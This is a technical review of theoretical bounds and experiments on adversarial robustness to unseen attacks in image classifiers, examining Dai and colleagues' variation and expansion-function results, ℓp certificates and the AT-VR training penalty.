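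One can also keep cross-entropy and find its maximum for the specific network, since bounded pixel values mean that a fixed network's logits are bounded too. If no wrong logit can exceed the correct one by more than 30, cross-entropy over ten classes is at most about 32.2, and the sampling term rises from 0.014 to 0.44. Proving such a limit for a real network is a separate problem. For statements about only the images actually measured, Nern and colleagues give a version of their theorem for a fixed data set, which has no sampling term and needs no upper limit on the loss.

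Hoeffding's inequality also requires the model to be chosen before the sample is drawn, as Nern and colleagues state. The sample therefore can't be the training images, because the network's weights depend on them. It also can't be a test set that the defender has used to select a checkpoint, unless the bound allows for the selection. A defender who wants to choose freely among 100 checkpoints, all fixed in advance, can divide δ by 100, which increases the sampling term from 0.014 to 0.020.

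Measurements on the training data can mislead badly. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a lower bound on the sample generalization gap for squared loss, with labels between −1 and 1 and an ℓ2 attack of one fixed radius r. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, which no model can predict, and let R̂ be the clean loss measured on the training data. A model with Lipschitz constant K satisfies

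L_N(f) − L̂_N(f) ≥ σ² − ( √R̂ + K·r )².

The expected loss cannot fall below the noise, but a model that memorizes noisy labels can have a measured loss far below it. If the model is also smooth, an attack raises the measured loss only a little. With σ² = 0.25, R̂ = 0.01 and K·r = 0.1, the measured adversarial loss is at least 0.21 below the expected one. This gap arises even though the attack is the same in training and in use, so it is in addition to any increase in loss from a change of attack.

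### The term for the unseen attack

Dai and colleagues take Theorem 3.1 to suggest that penalizing displacement under one attack will make a model more resistant to others. The bound supports this only indirectly, because one of its two terms depends on the unseen target attack.

The source term can in fact be dropped. If the source attacker may leave an input unchanged, as with ℓp balls, StAdv and Recolor, then L_S(h) ≥ L(h), and so

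L_T(h) − L_S(h) ≤ L_T(h) − L(h) ≤ ρ · E[ Δ_T(x) ].

This is Nern and colleagues' bound applied to the target. When the target loss exceeds the source loss, only the target's displacement limits the gap, so lowering the source's displacement helps only to the extent that the target's falls too. When the source loss is larger, the same argument bounds the gap using only the source's displacement, which training can lower directly.

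On a real network the two terms can be very unequal. Displacement can't exceed variation, so the average source displacement is at most 0.78 for the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 from 2022. If its measured losses are exact, the two displacements must add up to at least 8.2, the same minimum as for its variation, so the StAdv displacement is at least 7.4. The ramp loss would then need a width above 10.5 to give a bound below 100% on this model's error rate under StAdv. At that width, an image would count as fully safe only if its correct class were about 36,000 times as probable as the runner-up.

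Dai and colleagues tested whether displacement and loss move together in practice. They took a WideResNet-28-10 trained on ℓ2 attacks and fine-tuned it on ℓ2 and StAdv attacks for 25 epochs, once without a penalty, once with a penalty on displacement under random noise, and once with a penalty on displacement under attack. In all three runs, the sum of the two displacements tracked the gap between union loss and clean loss, and both were much lower with either penalty. The gap widened during every run. With a penalty, both losses fell but clean loss fell faster, while without one, clean loss fell and union loss rose. This is good evidence that a penalty can reduce the quantities in Corollary 3.2 when the defender knows both attacks. The experiment doesn't test whether a penalty on a known attack reduces displacement under an unknown one.

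Displacement is also an unreliable way to rank models. Nern and colleagues tested six pairings of a pretrained network with a new task. The two pairings with by far the largest feature displacements (53.2 and 15.7) also had the largest differences between clean and adversarial loss (9.4 and 4.14), but the pairing with the third largest displacement (2.75) had the smallest difference (0.14).

### Certificates for every ℓp norm

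Some guarantees that hold when the attack changes don't involve a loss function. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) consider a classifier whose prediction provably stays the same within an ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ and an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε_∞ around an input. They ask how large an ℓp ball those two guarantees cover, for any p in between. They assume that neither ball contains the other, which in d dimensions means ε_∞ < ε₁ < d·ε_∞. This is realistic, since at the radii in their experiments, no adversarial example that an ℓ1 attack found against normally trained networks lay in the ℓ∞ ball, and none that an ℓ∞ attack found lay in the ℓ1 ball.

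For an arbitrary classifier, the guarantee extends to the largest ℓp ball that fits inside the union of the two. Its radius is

( ε_∞^p + (ε₁ − ε_∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1) )^(1/p).

An affine classifier, one whose scores are linear functions plus constants, does better. Its decision boundary between two classes is flat. If both balls lie on one side of a flat boundary, so does every point on a line between them, and the guarantee covers their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing both. The largest ℓp ball inside the hull has radius

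ε₁ / ( ε₁/ε_∞ − α + α^q )^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε_∞ and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

In the linear example, the margin at (1, 0) is 4. The best ℓ1 attack changes only the first coordinate, where each unit of change reduces the margin by 4, so it needs a radius of 1. An ℓ∞ attack changes both coordinates and needs a radius of 4/7, or 0.571. The ratio of these radii is 1.75, so α = 0.75, and for p = 2 the hull formula gives 1/√(1 + 0.5625) = 0.8. The true ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 4/5, so the hull bound is exact here. The union formula gives only 0.71. Both bounds certify the input against the earlier source attack of radius 0.5, but neither covers the target attack of radius 1, which succeeds.

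The difference grows with the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072. For ε_∞ = 8/255 and ε₁ = 8, whose ratio is exactly 255, the union gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.147. The hull gives 0.501, which just covers the usual ℓ2 threat model. With the same ε_∞ and ε₁, the hull gives ℓp radii of 1.26 for p = 1.5 and 0.199 for p = 3.

A neural network built from ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) divides the input space into regions with flat sides and is affine within each. A forward pass is enough to compute the affine function around an input and the distances from that input to the region's sides and to the decision boundaries. The hull formula holds for the network if ε₁ and ε_∞ are each set to the smaller of these two distances, measured in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms respectively. Croce and Hein also built a training penalty, MMR-Universal, that pushes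 the region sides and the decision boundaries away from the training points. They report that the resulting networks were the first with non-trivial proofs of robustness to ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks at once.

Under the 2022 paper's definitions, an ℓ2 attack that reaches outside both balls is unforeseen, but the certificate still covers it because of the classifier's shape. The certificate covers only attacks that stay inside the hull, and StAdv can leave the hull with a shift of a single pixel. The certificate also applies to one input at a time, so a claim about accuracy requires computing it across a test set.

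### Learning with access to the unknown attack

Some threat models are easier to attack than to describe. For example, nobody has an exact definition of the images that a person could not tell apart from a given photograph. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies a learner that has no description of the threat model and can only run an attack. In one version, the attack is a perfect "mistake oracle", which finds an input that the current model gets wrong whenever the threat model contains one. In another version, the attack may miss some of these inputs.

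In a simple case, a defender can use a perfect attack to find a robust classifier without knowing what kind of alteration the attacker makes. Suppose the defender has a million candidate classifiers for a two-class problem, at least one of which is right on every input the attacker can produce, and answers by majority vote. Whenever the attack finds an altered training image that the majority gets wrong, the defender discards every candidate that got it wrong, which is at least half of them. After at most 19 successful attacks, only a robust candidate is left.

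With an imperfect attack, the procedure still ends, but the resulting model is robust only to the adversarial examples that attack can find. Whether or not the attack is perfect, the guarantee covers the training images, and extending it to new images requires enough data. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) therefore tracks both the number of labelled examples and the number of calls to the attack.

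This assumption is much stronger than the one behind the variation bound. As Dai and colleagues pointed out in 2022, the oracle gives the learner access to the target attack during training, while the learner in their own work sees only a weaker attack. Oracle access describes a defender who can run a new attack once someone has published it, so it doesn't help when the attack first appears.

### Attacks whose robustness conflicts

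None of these results establishes whether a model can resist both attacks. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that such a model need not exist in a simple statistical setting, because robustness to one type of ℓp or spatial perturbation reduces robustness to another.

A simple example shows how two attacks can conflict. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong coordinate equal to y, and 100 weak coordinates equal to 0.1·y. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.2 can flip the sign of every weak coordinate but can only shrink the strong one from 1 to 0.8 in magnitude, so a classifier that uses only the strong coordinate is perfectly robust to it. An ℓ1 attack of radius 2 can flip the sign of the strong coordinate but can only shrink the sum of the weak ones from 10 to 8 in magnitude, so a classifier that uses only that sum is perfectly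 robust to this attack.

Consider an input whose strong coordinate is −1 and whose weak coordinates are all +0.1. The ℓ1 attack can produce it from the positive class, and the ℓ∞ attack can produce it from the negative class. Any label a classifier gives this input is therefore wrong for one of the two classes. If the classes are equally common, no classifier can have a union accuracy above 50%, although 100% is possible against either attack alone. A penalty on displacement cannot change this. By Corollary 3.2, any network with a low clean loss on these data must have large displacements, and a penalty strong enough to remove them would raise the clean loss.

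Whether photographs behave like this has to be tested by experiment. Tramèr and Boneh found similar trade-offs on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Training on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together gave only 50% robust accuracy on MNIST. They attribute part of the shortfall to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop pointing towards damaging changes, so the attack used in training misses them. That part is a failure of training, so the 50% figure doesn't measure how far the attacks conflict.

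They also built attacks that blend two perturbation types, which lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models further. A blend can lie outside both original threat models, so union accuracy over the two attacks doesn't measure robustness to it. Croce and Hein's hull, however, contains every weighted average of an ℓ1 change and an ℓ∞ change.

### What each result requires

| Result | Assumptions | What it bounds | Can a defender compute it? |
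|---|---|---|---|
| Variation bound, Dai and colleagues, 2022 | T contains S; Lipschitz loss and top classifier | Target loss minus source loss | Only with T |
| Theorem 3.1, Dai and colleagues, 2025 | Any two attacks; bounded Lipschitz loss; model fixed before sampling | Difference between the two adversarial losses | The source term, yes; the target term, only with T |
| Corollary 3.2, Dai and colleagues, 2025 | As for Theorem 3.1 | Union loss minus clean loss | Only with both attacks |
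| Nern and colleagues | One attack; bounded Lipschitz loss; model fixed before sampling | Adversarial loss minus clean loss | Estimate only, since a search may miss the largest displacement |
| Croce and Hein | Piecewise affine network; ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances to the nearest boundaries | Radius of a safe ℓp ball around one input | Yes, without running an attack |
| Montasser and colleagues | An attack on T available during training | Expected error under T | Only with an attack on T |
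| Tramèr and Boneh | A simple statistical model of the data | Best possible robustness to several attacks at once | Not for real images |
| More and colleagues | Squared loss; noisy labels; Lipschitz model; one ℓ2 radius | Expected minus measured adversarial loss, from below | Only with the label noise and a Lipschitz constant |

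## Estimating target variation from source variation

The variation bound depends on V(h, T), but a defender who does not know the target T can measure and lower only V(h, S), the variation over the source. Lowering V(h, S) helps against T only if features that barely move under the source attack cannot move far under the target attack. In 2022 Dai and colleagues expressed this assumption with an expansion function, which they took from Ye and colleagues' work on classifiers for new domains.

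### The expansion function and Corollary 4.4

Fix a source S, a target T and a class of feature extractors. A function s, whose values may be infinite, is an expansion function from S to T if

1. s is increasing, with s(v) ≥ v for every v ≥ 0;
2. s(0) = 0, and s(v) tends to 0 as v tends to 0;
3. V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every h in the class.

The simplest example is a straight line, s(v) = c·v, which means that no extractor in the class has a target variation more than c times its source variation. Property 2 keeps the definition from being trivial, because without it a function that is infinite everywhere would qualify for any pair of attacks.

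Theorem 4.2 bounds the threat-model generalization gap by ρ·σ_G·V(h, T), where ρ and σ_G are the Lipschitz constants of the loss and the top classifier. Property 3 then gives

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ_G · V(h, T) ≤ ρ · σ_G · s(V(h, S)).

By Corollary 4.4, if an algorithm returns a model with s(V(h, S)) ≤ v with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm generalizes from S to T with allowance ρ·σ_G·v.

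Since s is increasing, a defender who lowers V(h, S) tightens the bound for every target that has an expansion function, even without knowing which target the attacker will use. But s depends on T, so the defender doesn't know how tight the bound has become. If s is linear, halving the source variation halves the bound, but a bound reduced from 20 to 10 still allows a gap of 10.

Ye and colleagues originally took S to be the training domains and T to be all domains, including unseen ones. They treat a problem as harder if its expansion function grows faster, and call it unlearnable if no expansion function exists for it. For example, suppose that images with label 0 have a red background and images with label 1 have a blue one in every training domain, and that the unseen domains swap the colours. Background colour has no variation across the training domains but a lot across all domains,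 so s(0) would have to be positive. *HYPO* (2024) reuses this definition and the bounds built on it to argue for reducing the variation of features within each class.

Ye and colleagues required the inequality only for informative features, meaning those whose distributions differ enough between classes. They tested this on Office-Home, a collection of object images in several visual styles, with about 2 million features from thousands of trained ResNet-50 networks. Some uninformative features hardly varied across the training domains but varied widely across all domains, so no expansion function covered the full set of features. They could draw one for the features with an informativeness of at least 0.15. A stricter threshold allowed a flatter function, but features that meet it are harder to learn.

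Without such a filter, the 2022 definition requires every extractor in the class to satisfy property 3, which makes an expansion function much harder to obtain.

### When no expansion function exists

If S = T, then s(v) = v is a valid expansion function. Now suppose the source contains only the clean input, S(x) = {x}, as in ordinary training without an attack. Then V(h, S) = 0 for every extractor. Property 2 requires s(0) = 0, so property 3 would require V(h, T) = 0 for every h in the class. No expansion function exists if even one extractor's features change somewhere in T(x) for a non-negligible share of inputs. If the class contains only constant extractors, however, s(v) = v is valid.

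A larger source doesn't remove the problem if the class is flexible enough. Let the inputs be single numbers, the only clean input be 0, the source be all numbers within 0.5 of it, and the target all numbers within 1. Consider

h(a) = K · max(0, a − 0.5) + K · max(0, −a − 0.5).

A network h with two ReLU units can be zero throughout the source interval, so that V(h, S) = 0, and rise with slope K outside it. It then reaches K/2 at the edge of the target, so V(h, T) = K/2, and K can be as large as we like. Any class that contains these networks for every K has no expansion function from S to T.

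After proving that linear extractors have linear expansion functions, Dai and colleagues conjectured in the 2022 paper that ResNet-18 networks behave similarly because neural networks are piecewise linear. The two-unit network in the example is piecewise linear too, so for the conjecture to hold, something must also stop a network from being nearly flat in the regions the source attack reaches and steep just beyond them.

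The training objective allows a network to have small source variation but large target variation. A network that is constant within each S(x) and ranks the correct class highest has low source loss and zero source variation, however steep it is elsewhere. An informativeness condition wouldn't exclude such a network either, since the constant values can differ between classes. Experiments are needed to determine whether real training produces such networks.

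### Linear feature extractors

Theorem 4.7 covers extractors of the form h(x) = Wx + b. The source is an ℓp ball of radius ε₁, and the target is the union of that ball with an ℓq ball of radius ε₂. If the condition number of W (its largest singular value divided by its smallest) is at most some finite B for every extractor in the class, then a linear expansion function exists for any data distribution.

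The proof bounds the target variation from above and the source variation from below. For two ℓ2 balls, with ε₂ ≥ ε₁, these bounds are

V(h, T) ≤ 2ε₂ · σ_max(W) and V(h, S) ≥ 2ε₁ · σ_min(W).

Dividing one by the other gives s(v) = B·(ε₂/ε₁)·v. For other norms, the slope also includes a power of n, the number of input values, because balls of different shapes extend further beyond each other in higher dimensions. For example, the slope is B·max(√n·ε₂, ε₁)/ε₁ for an ℓ2 source and a target that adds an ℓ∞ ball.

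The condition number is unnecessary. The variation of a linear extractor over an ℓ2 ball is exactly 2ε·σ_max(W), so σ_max cancels in the ratio of target to source variation. B appears only because the proof bounds the source variation from below with σ_min, which is looser than using σ_max.

A shorter argument covers all the norms at once, and other attacks besides. Suppose that T(x) fits inside S(x) after enlarging S(x) by a factor c about the clean input. Any two points x₁ and x₂ of T(x) can then be written as

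x₁ = x + c(u₁ − x) and x₂ = x + c(u₂ − x),

with u₁ and u₂ in S(x). Since h is linear apart from a constant that cancels,

h(x₁) − h(x₂) = c · W(u₁ − u₂) = c · ( h(u₁) − h(u₂) ).

The features of x₁ and x₂ are therefore at most c times as far apart as the most distant features in S(x). Averaging over the data gives

V(h, T) ≤ c · V(h, S),

so s(v) = c·v is an expansion function for all linear extractors, whatever their condition numbers. If T is exactly S enlarged c times, the two sides are equal.

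For the earlier extractor h(a, b) = (4a, 3b), doubling the ℓ2 radius from 0.5 to 1 gives c = 2, and the variation also doubles, from 4 to 8. The condition number is 4/3, so the paper's formula gives 10.7 for the target variation. If the target is instead an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, its corners lie 0.71 from the centre, so c = √2. The true variation is then 5, while the scaling argument gives 5.66 and the paper's formula gives 7.54.

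The scaling argument also limits how much larger a linear extractor's target variation can be than its source variation. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so two CIFAR-10 images are at most √3,072, or 55.4, apart in ℓ2 distance. For an ℓ2 source of radius 0.5, c is therefore at most 111 for any attack, including StAdv and Recolor.

The reverse direction can fail. StAdv moves pixels, so it cannot change an image x of a single uniform colour. Its set of perturbed images then contains only x, and enlarging that set adds nothing. StAdv does change ordinary photographs, but it has little effect inside flat areas such as a clear sky, where an ℓ2 attack can change pixels freely. A linear feature that depends mostly on flat areas can therefore have a small variation over StAdv and a much larger one over an ℓ2 ball.

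### A check on Gaussian data

Dai and colleagues measured expansion functions for linear extractors on artificial data. They drew 1,000 points for each of two classes from Gaussian distributions centred at 0.25 and 0.75 on the first coordinate and at 0 on all the others, and clipped every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1. They then drew 100 extractors with random weights, computed each one's source and target variation, and found the lowest line through the origin that lies on or above all 100 pairs of values. The slope of that line is the largest ratio of target to source variation among the 100 extractors.

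The experiment had three settings with n = 25, which differed in the spread of the data and the number of features, and one with n = 100. The source radius was 0.01 and the target radius 0.05. The scaling argument limits the slope to 5√n for an ℓ2 source and an ℓ∞ target, because the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 are at an ℓ2 distance of 0.05·√n from its center. This limit is 25 for n = 25 and 50 for n = 100. For the other three pairs of source and target norms, the limit is 5.

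| Source and target | Limit, n = 25 | Measured, n = 25 | Limit, n = 100 | Measured, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 to ℓ∞ | 25 | 20.67 to 21.69 | 50 | 39.09 |
| ℓ2 to ℓ2 | 5 | 5.00 to 5.02 | 5 | 5.01 |
| ℓ∞ to ℓ∞ | 5 | 4.87 to 4.97 | 5 | 4.87 |
| ℓ∞ to ℓ2 | 5 | 1.21 to 1.32 | 5 | 1.00 |

From ℓ2 to ℓ∞, the measured slopes are about four fifths of the limit. An extractor reaches the limit only if the direction it stretches most points exactly at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, which almost never happens with random weights. The paper's formula multiplies the same limit by B. A random 25-by-25 matrix usually has a condition number above 40, which would put the slope for 25 features above 1,000.

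The second and third rows also test the accuracy of the measurement. When the target is the source enlarged five times, the true ratio is exactly 5 for every linear extractor. The measured ratios are up to 0.4% too high for ℓ2 and up to 2.6% too low for ℓ∞. These errors come from the search for the most distant features or from clipping the altered inputs to the range of the data.

The researchers also trained linear models on these data with a penalty on source variation. In every setting, the penalty reduced the gap between target and source loss over a range of target radii. The penalty did more than rescale the features, because training could also change the top classifier, a second linear layer, and rescaling alone would have left the gap unchanged. They plotted accuracy in one setting, where the penalty lowered it at small target radii and generally raised it at larger ones. They measured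 most of these gaps on the training data because the bound concerns a change of attack, not of sample. One check on 2,000 fresh points showed the same trend.

### Measurements on ResNet-18

Theorem 4.7 has no counterpart for neural networks, so the evidence is only empirical. Dai and colleagues trained 15 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with and without the variation penalty, and saved each one every ten epochs and at its best epoch, which gave 315 checkpoints for each source. They measured the variation of the logits over the source and several targets and again drew the lowest line above all the points. They did the same for 300 untrained ResNet-18s with random weights. The table compares the slopes with the limits for linear extractors from the scaling argument.

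| Source | Target | Limit if linear | 315 trained | 300 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 2 | 1.72 | 1.50 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | source + ℓ2, 0.5 | 15.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | StAdv, 0.05 | 31.9 | 1.29 | not measured |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | source + ℓ∞, 8/255 | 3.48 | 16.12 | 13.43 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 2 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv, 0.05 | 111 | 14.32 | not measured |

In each of these cases, target variation rose with source variation, and a line of finite slope lay above all the points. The slopes were similar when variation was measured in the layer before the fully connected part of the network. This is reasonable evidence that networks trained this way tend to have low target variation when they have low source variation.

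Two rows are inconsistent with a nearly linear network. From the ℓ2 source to the ℓ∞ target, a linear extractor could have a ratio of at most 3.48, but at least one trained checkpoint had a ratio of 16. Either the logits change much faster outside the ℓ2 ball than inside it, or the search missed much of the variation inside the ball. From ℓ2 radius 0.5 to radius 1, a linear extractor would have a ratio of exactly 2, but no checkpoint exceeded 1.14. A network can flatten out with distance, but it would be odd for all 315 trained networks and 300 random ones to do so this strongly. A search that fell well short of the maximum variation in the larger ball would also produce such low ratios.

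For the union targets, Dai and colleagues also approximated the variation, using the larger of the variations over the two balls. The true variation can be larger, because the most distant pair of features may come from one point in each ball. By the triangle inequality through the clean input, it is at most the sum of the two variations, so the approximation can understate it by at most a factor of two.

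The fit was much poorer with StAdv as the source. Using 60 ResNet-18s trained on StAdv with a bound of 0.03, Dai and colleagues found slopes of 28.61 to ℓ∞ at 8/255, 3.64 to ℓ2 at 0.5, and 2.80 to StAdv at 0.05. The points rose steeply near zero and more gently further out, so a single line drawn above all of them lay far above most. They suggest using two line segments instead, with the steeper one near zero.

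The steep part of the curve matters most because a penalty on source variation moves models towards zero source variation. If the curve rises steeply and then flattens, a model far from zero can lose most of its source variation and keep most of its target variation. Measurements near zero are also not enough to distinguish a very steep curve from a jump. With a jump, target variation stays above some positive level however small source variation becomes, so no expansion function exists.

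### Why a fitted slope does not prove the bound

Property 3 concerns every extractor in the class, but a slope fitted to a sample is only the largest ratio among the sampled models. Adding models can raise this slope but never lower it, so it is at best a lower bound on the true slope.

In the ResNet-18 data, for example, the line fitted to trained networks from ℓ2 radius 0.5 to radius 1 has a slope of 1.14, while the line for random networks has a slope of 1.18. At least one random ResNet-18 therefore lies above the trained networks' line. Taken at face value, the measurements show that s(v) = 1.14v is not an expansion function for the class of ResNet-18 networks.

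The effective sample is also smaller than the number of checkpoints, because the 315 checkpoints for each source come from 15 training runs, and successive checkpoints of one run resemble each other. The 300 random networks are independent, but their source variation covers a narrow range, roughly 0.25 to 0.40 for ℓ∞ and 0.02 to 0.03 for ℓ2. We therefore can't tell from them whether the line fits across the wider ranges of the trained networks, which run from near zero to above 7 for ℓ∞ and to about 1 for ℓ2.

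However, the inequality need not hold for the whole class, because the proof of Corollary 4.4 uses property 3 only for the model that training returns. If that model satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) with probability at least 1 − δ′, the corollary's conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. Steep two-unit networks that training never produces do not affect this result.

Sampled training runs are the right evidence for this weaker condition. Among 16 independent runs of one randomized procedure, each is equally likely to have the highest ratio, so a new run has at most a 1/16 (about 6%) chance of exceeding the slope fitted to the other 15. This figure applies only roughly to the 2022 runs, because they used several penalty strengths. It does not apply to a different architecture, data set or training method.

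Fitting the slope requires running the target attack, and a defender who can do that can measure V(h, T), or the target loss itself, directly. An expansion function is therefore mainly useful for justifying a penalty on source variation. For an unseen attack, the defender has to assume that a suitable function exists. Dai and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation of the method and say it is unclear whether neural networks have an expansion function even between ℓp balls. Elsewhere they take the method's gains in accuracy to suggest that one exists. Those gains could occur without one, since a penalty can make the trained models more robust on average without any bound that holds for all of them.

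### Predicted and measured target loss

The fitted slopes allow a direct test of Corollary 4.4. With logits as the features and cross-entropy as the loss, the predicted limit on the target loss is

L_S(f) + √2 · slope · V(h, S).

Dai and colleagues computed this prediction for four ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and compared it with the measured loss. They trained two networks against each source attack (ℓ∞ and ℓ2), one with the penalty and one without. The ℓ∞-trained network without the penalty had a source loss of 0.93 and a source variation of 4.90. The slope to ℓ∞ attacks at 16/255 is 1.72, so the predicted loss is 0.93 + √2·1.72·4.90 = 12.85. The penalty lowered the source variation to 0.98 and raised the source loss to 1.26. For the ℓ2-trained networks, it lowered the source variation from 0.78 to 0.20 and raised the source loss from 0.64 to 0.85.

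| Source | Target | Predicted, no penalty | Measured, no penalty | Predicted, penalty | Measured, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | StAdv, 0.05 | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv, 0.05 | 16.51 | 12.26 | 4.88 | 2.10 |

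Ten of the twelve predictions exceed the measured loss, usually by a wide margin. The predictions are closer to the measured loss with the penalty, but mainly because the source variation in the formula is smaller. For ℓ∞ attacks at 16/255, the penalty lowered the prediction by 9.21 and the measured loss by only 0.68.

The predictions also put the attacks in the wrong order, so a defender who used them to decide which attack to prepare for would choose the wrong one. For all four networks, the formula gives the highest loss under the ℓ∞ target, but the measured loss is highest under StAdv. For the ℓ2-trained network without the penalty, the measured loss under StAdv is more than four times the loss under the ℓ∞ attack.

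Dai and colleagues attribute the largest error, a predicted 18.52 against a measured 2.65, to the straight line, which lies further above the points as source variation grows. They suggest that a logarithmic curve might reduce it. That could help where the slope is steep, but much of the error comes from Theorem 4.2, which gives a positive bound even when the target is no harder than the source. From the ℓ∞ source to the ℓ2 target, the slope is 1.00, the lowest that the definition allows, and the ℓ2 attack adds nothing to the source loss of 0.93, yet the prediction is 7.86. All of that excess comes from the theorem. For ℓ∞ attacks at 16/255, a slope of 1 would also give 7.86, more than three times the measured 2.44, so no choice of curve could bring the prediction close.

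The two remaining predictions, for the ℓ2-trained networks attacked at radius 1, are too low. The measured loss exceeds the prediction by 0.02 without the penalty and by 0.35 with it. These are also the only two of the twelve predictions that are better than guessing among ten classes, which has a cross-entropy of 2.30.

The smaller failure could be due to rounding or to the choice of images, but 0.35 is too large to be due to rounding. Theorem 4.2 can't be the cause, because it holds for any set of images, provided the same images are used for all the quantities and the searches find the true maxima. For the network with the penalty, the theorem requires V(h, T) to be at least the loss gap divided by √2, which is (1.51 − 0.85)/√2, or 0.47. That is 2.3 times the reported source variation of 0.20, but the fitted line allows a ratio of only 1.14. So either at least one of the measurements is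 wrong, the measurements come from different images, or the line was fitted without this network.

The error is most likely in the target variation. If the search underestimated it in the ball of radius 1, all the ratios for this target would be too low. That would also explain why the slope is so far below 2, the value for a linear extractor. During training, the search took ten steps of size 0.075. If it used the same settings here, with steps of that length, each point could move at most 0.75, which is too short to reach the edge of the ball of radius 1. In the Gaussian experiment, the step size grew with the radius, and the measured ratio between ℓ2 balls was almost exactly right.

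The estimate of source variation could be too low instead. To raise the prediction to 1.51 with the slope unchanged, source variation would have to be about 0.41, twice the reported value. That is possible because training with the penalty lowers the variation that the search finds, but could leave some that it misses. The source loss is less likely to be wrong, since it would have to be 1.19 instead of 0.85, and loss under a small ℓ2 attack is much easier to measure accurately than variation.

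The minimum for V(h, T) is a useful routine check because it requires only the two adversarial losses, which robustness evaluations usually record. If a search over a target finds a variation below this minimum, the search needs more steps, larger steps or more starting points before anyone fits a slope to its results.

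## Computing variation and training with the penalty

Corollary 4.4 bounds the target loss by the source loss plus a term that grows with source variation, and a defender can lower both without knowing the target attack. In 2022 Dai and colleagues added source variation to the objective of adversarial training, a method they call AT-VR. It chooses the model f = g∘h that minimizes

(1/n) Σ [ max over x′ in S(x_i) of loss(f(x′), y_i) + λ · max over x₁, x₂ in S(x_i) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].

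The first term is the ordinary adversarial loss on training image x_i. The second is the largest distance between the features of any two altered copies of that image. The penalty strength λ weights the second term, and λ = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training. Each image needs two searches, one for the altered copy with the highest loss and one for the pair with the most distant features. The training step then holds all three copies fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower the sum.

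The theory doesn't determine the value of λ used in training. With cross-entropy on the logits and an expansion function of slope c, the bound is L_S(f) + √2·c·V(h, S), so minimizing it would require λ = √2·c. Since c is at least 1, λ would be at least 1.41, and the slope of 14.32 fitted from ℓ2 to StAdv would make it about 20. Dai and colleagues used values of 1 or less when they applied this objective to logits.

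### Searching for the two most distant points

For an ℓp ball of radius ε, the 2022 paper computes the second term with its Algorithm 1:

1. Make two copies of the image, add separate uniform noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value of each, and project both copies onto the ball. Call them x₁ and x₂.
2. Compute v = ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ and its gradient with respect to each point.
3. Move each point along its own gradient with step size α, and project it back onto the ball.
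4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 n times, then return the final distance.

Algorithm 1 is PGD with two moving points and a different objective. The printed update adds α times the raw gradient, so the step size depends on the scale of the features. PGD usually takes the sign of the gradient for ℓ∞ and rescales the gradient to length 1 for ℓ2, so that α alone sets the step size. The projection in Algorithm 1 enforces only the radius. An implementation for images should also clip pixel values to between 0 and 1, or it will measure features of invalid images.

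The linear extractor h(a, b) = (4a, 3b) from earlier illustrates the search. In this example, the input is (1, 0), the ℓ2 ball has radius 0.5, gradients are rescaled to length 1, and α = 0.25. If the random starting points are (1.20, 0.10) and (0.90, −0.30), their features are (4.8, 0.3) and (3.6, −0.9), which are 1.70 apart. This distance increases fastest when x₁ moves in the direction (0.8, 0.6) and x₂ in the direction (−0.8, −0.6).

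| | x₁ | x₂ | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.20, 0.10) | (0.90, −0.30) | 1.70 |
| After step 1 | (1.40, 0.25) | (0.72, −0.42) | 3.37 |
| After step 2 | (1.43, 0.26) | (0.66, −0.37) | 3.60 |
| True maximum | (1.50, 0) | (0.50, 0) | 4.00 |

In step 1, x₁ stays inside the ball. The move takes x₂ to (0.70, −0.45), which is 0.54 from the centre, so the projection pulls it back to (0.72, −0.42). In step 2, both points leave the ball and the projection returns them. From then on they slide along the edge of the ball towards the horizontal axis, where h stretches most, and the distance reaches 3.96 after ten steps.

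An unfinished search also affects which weights the penalty changes. Suppose λ = 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and we train on the penalty alone. One training step with the two points from step 2 lowers the weight 4 to 3.93 and the weight 3 to 2.97. A step with the true maximum lowers the first weight to 3.90 and leaves the second at 3, because the variation depends only on the larger weight.

### The 2022 settings

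Dai and colleagues trained for 200 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Both searches took ten steps, with a step size of 2/255 for the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and 0.075 for the ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For each run, they reported the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test set, which makes the source accuracies slightly optimistic.

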